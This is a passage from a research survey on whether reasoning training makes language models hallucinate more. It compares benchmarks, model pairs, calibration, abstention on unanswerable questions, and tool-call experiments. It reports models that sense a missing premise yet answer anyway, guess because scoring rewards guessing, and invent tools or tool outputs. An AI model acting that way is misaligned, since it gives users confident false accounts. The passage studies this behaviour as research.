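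In its system cards from 2026 on, OpenAI measures factual errors mainly on conversations in which users had reported one by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The improvement per response was smaller because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each one.

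A small calculation shows how this can happen. If a model makes 10 claims per response and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

If a newer model has an error rate of 4% but makes 12 claims, the chance is

1 − 0.96<sup>12</sup> ≈ 39%.

GPT-5.5 makes a fifth fewer errors per claim than the older model, but its responses are almost as likely to contain an error because it makes more claims in each one. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for o3, though o3 added answers to questions that a more cautious model would have declined.

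OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. It made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*).

The pattern continued with GPT-6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol and is also less likely to repeat an error that a user had reported. OpenAI found the same when it compared the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with their predecessors. All three models improved most at very low reasoning settings. This suggests that the newer models depend less on written steps to get their facts right, though they may also have become better at leaving out claims they aren't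 sure of.

The choice of conversations may exaggerate this progress. Suppose two models are equally reliable but make different mistakes. If a tester keeps only conversations in which the first model made an error, the second will look better, because most of its errors are in the conversations the tester left out. The size of this effect depends on which models made the original errors, and OpenAI says only that they were earlier models. The company also warns that error rates on such difficult conversations are much higher than in normal use.

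### Scoring knowledge and guessing together

OpenAI's figures compare its own models on tests that change from card to card. AA-Omniscience, the set of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, compares models from many developers on the same questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention and so encourage overconfidence in later training. Their score therefore subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

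score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions.

It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that always declines gets 0. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering changes its expected score on that question, in units of one correct answer, by

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. On PersonQA, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26 under this formula, so o3's extra correct answers would not make up for its extra errors.

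Artificial Analysis separately reports a hallucination rate over the questions not answered correctly, a total that here also includes partial answers.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a harder set. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others. Models answer without tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new set, and their scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

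On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon have the lowest hallucination rates. Fable's number of wrong answers per 100 questions is its accuracy minus its score. For each Gemini model, that number is at most the hallucination rate, and would equal it only if the model got no question right.

| Model and reasoning setting | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate |
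|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | about 12 | about 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 78 | about 13 | about 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77 | about 13 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | – | at most 4 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | – | at most 4 | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | – | at most 8 | 8% |

Strong reasoning models thus differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. Fable gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly, while the two Gemini models do so for about one in 25. If Gemini 4 Argon answered half of all questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 2 in 100.

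Fable's hallucination rate of 57% makes its results look worse than they are, because the rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. At maximum effort, Fable answered about 91 of every 100 questions and got 87% of those right.

A high rate also does not necessarily mean that a model's estimates of its own accuracy are wrong. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it answers them all, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and scores 20 points more than a model that declines them all. But its hallucination rate is 100%, because it declined none of the questions it got wrong. Answering is therefore the best strategy for the score, even though it produces many hallucinations. In medicine or law, where a wrong answer can do much more harm than a missing one, a user might want the model to decline these questions.

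A model that stores few facts can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has the third-lowest rate, has only 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name. Models of this size store far fewer facts than the largest ones, so it probably avoids errors mainly by declining to answer most of the questions.

### Changes between generations

When Artificial Analysis launched the first version in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. A year later, Fable 5.2 reached 67 on the harder set of questions. Although the two scores aren't directly comparable, the increase shows that reasoning models have become much better at this combination of knowing facts and declining to guess.

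The developers' relative strengths have also changed. At the 2025 launch, Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's models did well mainly because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because they got more answers right. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead because of its accuracy, though The Decoder noted that hallucination rates remained high. By late 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rates. Developers can evidently change how readily a new generation of models guesses without giving up reasoning.

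A model's knowledge and its willingness to guess can also have different causes. Artificial Analysis suggested that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in the original results partly because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. A larger model can store more facts, but how readily it abstains depends more on what its later training rewards. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini with nearly the same accuracy, which is consistent with this.

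Results from commercial models can therefore disprove the claim that reasoning training always leaves a model with a high hallucination rate. They can't show whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would guess less without reasoning training, because developers also change the data, model size and rewards between releases, and they don't publicly release a copy of each model from just before that training. Researchers can test some open models both before and after reasoning training.

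## Open models compared before and after reasoning training

Some developers publish both a reasoning model's parameters and those of the model it was trained from, so researchers can test both on the same questions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* because earlier reports conflicted. DeepSeek had reported that R1's training improved its results on SimpleQA, while OpenAI had found more hallucination in o3 than in o1.

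### Twelve pairs on short factual questions

The researchers compared twelve reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason first. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 17,944 from TriviaQA, which is much easier, and had Qwen3-32B grade the answers. They sorted the models by training method: imitation of worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or imitation alone, mostly through distillation from a stronger reasoning model. The table shows the counterpart's accuracy first, then the reasoning model's.

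| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Both | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| Both | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
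| Reinforcement only | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
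| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models trained with both methods did better than their counterparts on both tests. Of the other eight, four did worse on both tests, and four did worse on one and better on the other.

Yao and colleagues conclude that training with a single method makes models more prone to hallucination, because the average of the SimpleQA and TriviaQA scores fell in all eight cases. But this average weights the two tests equally, although TriviaQA has four times as many questions. Compared with its base model, Qwen3-14B answered about 110 fewer SimpleQA questions correctly and about 300 more TriviaQA questions. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites the study as evidence that reasoning models consistently hallucinate more, but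 the first four rows contradict that claim.

The scores also measure accuracy, not hallucination, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes more false claims. Accuracy can also rise without false claims becoming less common, as it did for o3 on PersonQA.

The groups were also compared against different kinds of baselines. The researchers compared each model trained with a single method to the model its training had started from, but they did this for only one of the four models that improved, GLM-4-Z1-32B. Running DeepSeek-V3's base model would have cost too much, so they used the finished V3 chat model, and the base model for GLM-4-Z1-9B wasn't public. They compared Qwen3-32B with itself with reasoning turned off, which can't show what the training did. The claim that the full course of training makes models more factual therefore rests on one before-and-after comparison,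 in which accuracy rose by 2.7 points on TriviaQA and by 0.6 points, or about 26 questions, on SimpleQA.

Yao and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is unstable without imitation first, and that imitation alone teaches a model the format of reasoning without teaching it to search its memory. The full recipes may also have worked better because their training material covered more than mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1's later stages included ordinary writing and rewards for helpful responses, while DeepMath-Zero came out of a project on mathematics problems.

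Training seems unlikely to have damaged the models' knowledge by overwriting their parameters. If it had, the models whose parameters changed most should have lost the most accuracy. But GLM-4-Z1-32B improved, even though its parameters moved nearly 300 times as far on average as those of DeepMath-Zero, which lost 20 points on TriviaQA. DeepMath-Zero probably still stored most of the facts but had become worse at producing them.

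### Loops and mismatched answers

To see what went wrong, the researchers took wrong answers from one model of each kind and used Qwen3-32B to check the traces for two patterns.

They call the first flaw repetition, which means that the model keeps returning to the same faulty idea in slightly different words. When asked what Daemon Targaryen tells Rhaenyra in an episode of *House of the Dragon* about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero made up a line of dialogue and repeated it without reaching an answer.

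In the second pattern, think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the trace. A distilled Qwen model, asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace and then named Fred Hager. (The researchers list Keppard as correct. The band was in fact Jelly Roll Morton's, but the answer and the trace disagree either way.)

| Share of wrong answers with the pattern | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
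|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (both methods) | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement only) | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Distilled Qwen (imitation only) | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Both patterns were more common in DeepMath-Zero than in the GLM model, and repetition was also more common in the distilled model. But even if the two patterns never overlapped, they would account for only 22% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA. The study compared only one model of each kind, so the differences could come from something other than the training method. Some of what the study counts as hallucination is also a failure to finish, where the model gets stuck in a loop and loses accuracy without giving the user a false answer.

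### Agreement between repeated answers

Yao and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' uncertainty. They asked each model the same TriviaQA question ten times, took the most common answer, and treated its share of the ten as the model's confidence. If seven of ten answers name the same city, the confidence is 70%. They summarized the gap between confidence and accuracy as the expected calibration error. This measure sorts the questions into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

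ECE = Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*) · |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|,

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of questions in group *b* and *N* the total. A group with 80% confidence and 65% accuracy has a gap of 0.15.

Calibration error fell from 0.146 in GLM-4-32B-Base to 0.120 in its reasoning model. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.112 to 0.127 for the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers conclude that training with a single method damages calibration, and that models damaged this way usually hallucinate more.

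The rise in calibration error doesn't explain the mistakes. If a model repeats its answers as consistently as before but is right less often, its calibration error usually rises as a result. Qwen3-14B also had the largest increase in calibration error on TriviaQA, where its accuracy went up. Yoon and colleagues, who asked models to state their confidence, had found better calibration in nearly all the reasoning models they tested. Stated confidence can differ from consistency, since a model may give the same wrong answer ten times and still report low confidence.

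The researchers also report training a classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be right. They infer from the results that models trained with one method lose information about their own uncertainty. However, nine of the ten classifier scores they print are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies in the table above. One score is 15.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two outcomes. The figures look like a copying error and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

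### Long answers about real topics

Unlike a SimpleQA question, which asks for one particular fact, a request for a biography lets the model decide which facts to state and how many. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models on six sets of such requests, including 183 for biographies of people on Wikipedia. It compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with Qwen 2.5 32B.

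A tool called VeriScore split each response into claims that can be checked and looked for evidence through Google. If it found support for *F* of *T* claims, then

factual precision = *F* / *T*, and detail level = *F*.

Precision and the number of supported claims can each mislead when used alone. A biography that contains only one claim, a correct date, has a precision of 100%, but one with 45 supported claims out of 50 is far more useful despite its precision of 90%. A model can also raise its number of supported claims simply by making more claims, even if many of the added ones are false.

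| Model | Precision, all six sets | Supported claims, all six sets | Precision, biographies | Supported claims, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | 26.5% | 10.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 15.5% | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | 39.8% | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 31.8% | 19.0 |

Both reasoning models had lower precision than their counterparts on all six sets. QwQ did give more detail. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, it made about 43 supported claims per response, compared with 34 for Qwen 2.5. The precision scores suggest that it also made roughly 33 unsupported claims, up from Qwen 2.5's 12, so each additional supported claim came with about two unsupported ones. R1, by contrast, averaged fewer supported claims than V3.

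Readers might not notice these losses. GPT-4o rated QwQ's response more helpful than Qwen 2.5's in 68% of comparisons, and R1's more helpful than V3's in 55%.

The DeepSeek result is the opposite of the one on short questions, where R1 was more accurate than V3. Both results can be true. Reasoning may help R1 retrieve a fact that the user has specified, while its training may have made it more likely to add claims nobody asked for. The measures also differ, because the short-answer scores don't penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. VeriScore can label a true claim unsupported when evidence for it is hard to find, and Chen and colleagues didn't have people check the results. However, the same tool graded both models in each pair.

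Chen and colleagues suggest that factuality suffers because developers apply reinforcement learning mostly to mathematics and coding. They then trained a reasoning model with a reward for factual claims, which a later section describes.

### Summaries of a supplied document

The AI company Vectara also tested how faithfully DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 summarize about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles. Its detection model, HHEM, scored each summary from 0 to 1 for how well the document supported it, and a score below 0.5 counted as a hallucination. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports hallucinations in 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's. Semafor had covered the result by February 5, 2025, in *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models*.

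The size of the gap depended on the grader. When Vectara used pairs of large language models as judges, R1's hallucination rate was between 3.1% and 4.4% and V3's between 2.0% and 3.0%. R1's rate was still higher, but about one and a half times V3's instead of almost four times. OpenAI's o1 had more hallucinations in its summaries than GPT-4o according to HHEM, but fewer according to the other judges.

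Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, partly explains this. Five people reviewed 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged only one summary. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. In 33 of R1's 46, the added information was harmless and supported by general knowledge. For instance, R1 called a television program South Korean, and wrote "cannabis" where an article about a police raid on a grow house mentioned only plants. Excluding such cases, 13 of R1's summaries and 12 of V3's had hallucinations. These counts can't give overall rates, because Vectara chose only pairs that HHEM had judged differently. But they suggest that much of R1's excess consisted of true statements from outside the document, which violate source faithfulness but not factuality. Language models asked only whether a summary contained hallucinations agreed with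 the human reviewers on just 14% of R1's summaries, compared with 88% for HHEM, so such judges may have missed most of these additions.

Vectara also tested whether the written reasoning caused the hallucinations. It gave V3 the traces that R1 had written for the same documents and asked for a summary based on them. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than without the traces. When Vectara told V3 to think step by step on its own, the rate fell to 1.5%.

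| | No written steps | Model's own written steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 14.3% |

V3 hallucinated less when it wrote out its steps, but R1 hallucinated much more than V3 when both did. This suggests that R1's higher rate comes from its training or some other difference between the models, rather than from reasoning step by step. The comparison doesn't include R1 without a reasoning trace, which would show whether R1's own steps increase or reduce its hallucinations.

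The gap didn't last through later versions. In Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 12, 2025, which used the same documents, the May version of R1 had a hallucination rate of 7.7% and the March version of V3 had 8.0%. R1's rate had roughly halved and V3's had doubled, although R1 was still a reasoning model and V3 was still a chat model.

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the test with a set of more than 7,700 articles, many of them technical and some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new prompt forbids models to infer anything or use their own knowledge, but HHEM is still the grader. Rates on the two sets aren't comparable. GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 1.4% on the old documents and more than 10% on the new ones. R1 was also above 10% on the new set, while DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to the leading model's 3.3%. V3.2 is a later model than V3, so this doesn't repeat the original comparison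 between R1 and V3. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes further work at Vectara prompted by the limitations of existing hallucination detectors.

### What else differs within a pair

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model but trained them differently after that, so V3 is not simply R1 without the reasoning training. A difference between them could come from R1's training on reasoning problems, from the other material in R1's training, or from whatever in V3's chat training trained it to stick to a supplied text.

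Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was trained from rules out V3's separate training as an explanation, but reasoning training still changes several things at once. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models that accept images with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. All eight hallucinated more on five tests of what an image shows. Because this happened at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the researchers attribute it to reasoning rather than model size. But the training data also changed, and problems that a model can solve mostly from text might teach it to rely less on images, whether or not it writes a long reasoning trace.

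Results from *PhantomBench*, the test about things that don't exist, also suggest that the length of the reasoning isn't the main cause. The reasoning models it tested hallucinated more than the other models, as in earlier work, including a comparison by Li and Ng covered in a later section. But giving a reasoning model a larger reasoning budget didn't raise its hallucination rate. The reasoning models did better when asked directly whether something existed and worse on the other kinds of prompt, so they may have been able to recognize an invented thing but failed to question it when the prompt assumed it existed.

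Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only models that others had already trained, and they call for experiments that control the data, the number of training steps and the settings.

### A matched test

Yu and colleagues set out what such an experiment would have to show before anyone could say that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. It must change one specified thing and measure two outcomes. Let Δ*R* be the resulting change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. The experiment shows the trade-off if

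Δ*R* > δ<sub>*R*</sub> and Δ*F* < −δ<sub>*F*</sub>,

where δ<sub>*R*</sub> and δ<sub>*F*</sub> are the smallest gain and loss that matter, which the researchers choose in advance.

Both results must also be clear of chance. Suppose the margins are 5 points for mathematics and 2 points for factual questions. Training raises the mathematics score by 20 points, with a confidence interval from 17 to 23, and lowers the factual score by 4, with an interval from 1 to 7. The gain passes, but the loss might be only 1 point, so the experiment doesn't establish the trade-off. With more questions, the interval for the loss might narrow to between 3 and 5 points, and then it would. (The intervals must allow for the fact that there are two of them.)

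Everything except the factor under study has to stay fixed. If that factor is how a model runs, its parameters and other settings must be the same in both conditions. If it is training, both versions must start from the same model and differ only in the part of training under study. In either case, the same grader must score answers to the same questions. The experimenters also have to measure reasoning ability directly, since a model that writes longer traces or is labeled a "reasoning model" doesn't necessarily reason better.

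Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this standard, and none met it. Of these, 34 came from their own collection of 312 papers and company reports, which runs to August 30, 2026, and 24 came from further searches. None qualified even without the margins and the requirement to report uncertainty, so the sources failed because of how researchers set up the comparisons, not because of the size of the effects. Several of the studies that came closest are described above or in earlier sections.

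| Comparison | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: twelve pairs of models | Data, rewards and optimization change together, and there is no separate measure of reasoning ability |
| Chen and colleagues: long answers from two pairs | The models differ in more than reasoning, and so does the amount of detail in their answers |
| Gekhman and colleagues: traces with and without false facts | The researchers observed the false facts and didn't insert them |
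| Zhao and colleagues: longer reasoning in the same model | The number of tokens stands in for reasoning ability, and willingness to answer changes too |
| Qwen3 with reasoning on and off | Prompts and sampling settings differ, and accuracy rises overall although some correct answers become wrong |

The trade-off is therefore unproven, but Yu and colleagues stress that a study's failure to pass the test doesn't show an absence of harm. A study can fail because reliability held up, because nobody measured reasoning ability, or because two things changed at once, and most of the candidates in the table fail for the last two reasons. Yu and colleagues also cover only a selection of the work in the field.

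The formula does not define factual reliability, *F*, and the choice of definition could decide the result. On PersonQA, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but also more wrong ones. If the two models had been a properly matched pair, this result would have counted as a rise in *F* defined as accuracy, but a fall in *F* defined as the share of questions without a wrong answer. An experimenter would need to choose the measure and the margins in advance, and preferably report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

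Yu and colleagues describe an experiment that no one has yet run to test the suspicion that outcome rewards teach models to guess. Researchers would take several copies of one base model, assign different rewards to them at random, and keep the data, computing budget and optimization the same. They would repeat the training with several random seeds, then count how often each copy answers and how often it abstains.

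## Unanswerable questions and missing tools: whether reasoning training makes models answer anyway

The suspicion that outcome rewards teach models to guess rests on simple arithmetic, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out for tests in general. Unanswerable questions are a good way to test this suspicion, because the only right response is to decline.

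### When guessing pays

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. This holds even for a stranger's birthday, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

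The researchers also checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. A developer who picks whichever version of a model scores best on such tests will tend to pick one that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

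which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60%, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience corresponds to *t* = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into the question, so that a model can tell how sure it needs to be.

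The same arithmetic applies to any model graded this way, whether it reasons in writing, answers directly or searches the web first. Outcome rewards are one example of such grading.

But the arithmetic shows only which behavior scores best, not how far training moves a model towards it or whether a habit learned on mathematics problems carries over to other questions. Models also hallucinate before any reasoning training. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

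### Mathematics problems with a missing condition

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems. They gave each model problems with an essential part removed, both before and after this training.

In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has more than one solution, because the numbers could run from 1 to 69 with 7 missing or from 27 to 44 with 37 missing. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

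OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the problems, for example by deleting a condition, making one vague or adding an impossible one. Two of the researchers checked 300 rewrites and judged 87% correct. People verified all 246 problems in the test set. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model being tested didn't know the answer.

The four models rarely declined to answer unanswerable questions even before training, and all of them declined less often afterwards on all three question sets. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP, a set of school-level word problems.

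The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Each cell in the table shows the figure for standard training, then the figure for mixed training. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | Declined, UMWP | Declined, SelfAware | Declined, rewritten problems | Correct, GSM8K |
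|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

The mixture reduced accuracy only slightly on most solvable problems, though the models lost between 3 and 10 points on a set of 40 competition questions. A mixture with 1% unanswerable problems had almost no effect. With 50% unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% under the standard training. The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

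The two results in each pair in the table come from the same starting model and training algorithm, and both versions learned to reason before answering. The difference between 1% and 81% must therefore come mostly from which problems the training contained and which responses it rewarded, so reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't have to make a model answer everything.

The size of the original drop is less certain. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted as declining, so a model that pointed out the missing condition in other words was scored as if it had answered. Training that teaches a model to put a number in the box could lower the measured rate of declining for that reason alone. The results for factual questions also lack a control, because all the solvable problems were mathematical. Nobody knows how often the model that declined 99% of the SelfAware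 questions would decline factual questions that have an answer.

### Abstention from one training stage to the next

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts abstentions more generously, accepting any response that expresses uncertainty, asks for missing details or points out what is wrong with the question. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others omit necessary information, as when a dog owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

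"AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions" compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from: DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models' rate of abstention, or declining to answer, was lower by 24% on average. It was also lower on mathematics and science questions, even though s1.1 had become better at solving the answerable versions. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning traces but still gave a definite answer.

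Both of these reasoning models learned by imitating traces, so neither was trained directly with outcome rewards. They may have picked up the habit from a teacher model that was, or from worked solutions that always end in an answer.

The Tülu 3 models provide better evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning than a comparison of two finished models, because the Allen Institute for AI published a copy after every stage of training, so the effect of a single stage can be measured. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in the versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On most kinds of question, abstention improved during supervised fine-tuning and during preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses. It then got worse in the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Questions with missing context were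 an exception. Abstention on those had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, so reasoning training didn't cause that part of the loss.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, while its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of unanswerable problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed across effort settings.

A later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), compared reasoning and ordinary versions of a larger set of models, from six families and with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the gap. But a model that gets better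 at solving problems will show a wider gap even if it abstains as often as before, so the gap alone overstates the harm.

They also examined the traces and found that, within the first quarter, the reasoning models had usually identified that something was missing, then kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but try to solve it anyway. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a simple classifier that reads missing premises from a model's internal state kept working when the researchers transferred it between versions of the model. Ten training steps on the model's own outputs were enough to restore abstention. Such a quick repair suggests that the model could still detect the gap but had learned to answer regardless.

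Changing the prompt helps for the same reason. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a description of when a model should abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often.

### Calls to tools that aren't there

Many models now work as agents that call tools, which are outside programs such as a weather service or a calendar. An agent without the right tool should say so. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using requests built around 296 tools. In one test, the user asks the model to use a particular tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an unsuitable tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A response counts as a hallucination if the model invents a tool or its output, or tries to use the unsuitable tool.

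The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks, with the same data, rewards and settings. One version called tools directly, and the other had to reason first.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, unsuitable tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
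| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to the reasoning step. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons in the field, but the version that reasoned also learned the tasks much better, with its score rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other version. Perhaps any model that had learned to call tools that well would call them when it shouldn't. Comparing the other version with an early copy of the reasoning version that had the same score would help to separate these explanations.

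In another run, the researchers trained the same starting model only on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. This training involved no tools, yet the model hallucinated more in both tests as its mathematics improved. Practice at calling tools therefore can't explain the increase. But the experiment had no version trained to answer directly, so the cause could be the reasoning or a reward for always producing an answer.

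A general decline in following instructions doesn't seem to be the explanation, at least for the model trained on tool tasks. Its score on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

In a comparison of finished models, Yin and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters invented tools in 74.3% of cases where none were available, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But DeepSeek started from Qwen's specialized mathematics model, so the two models differ in more than the distillation.

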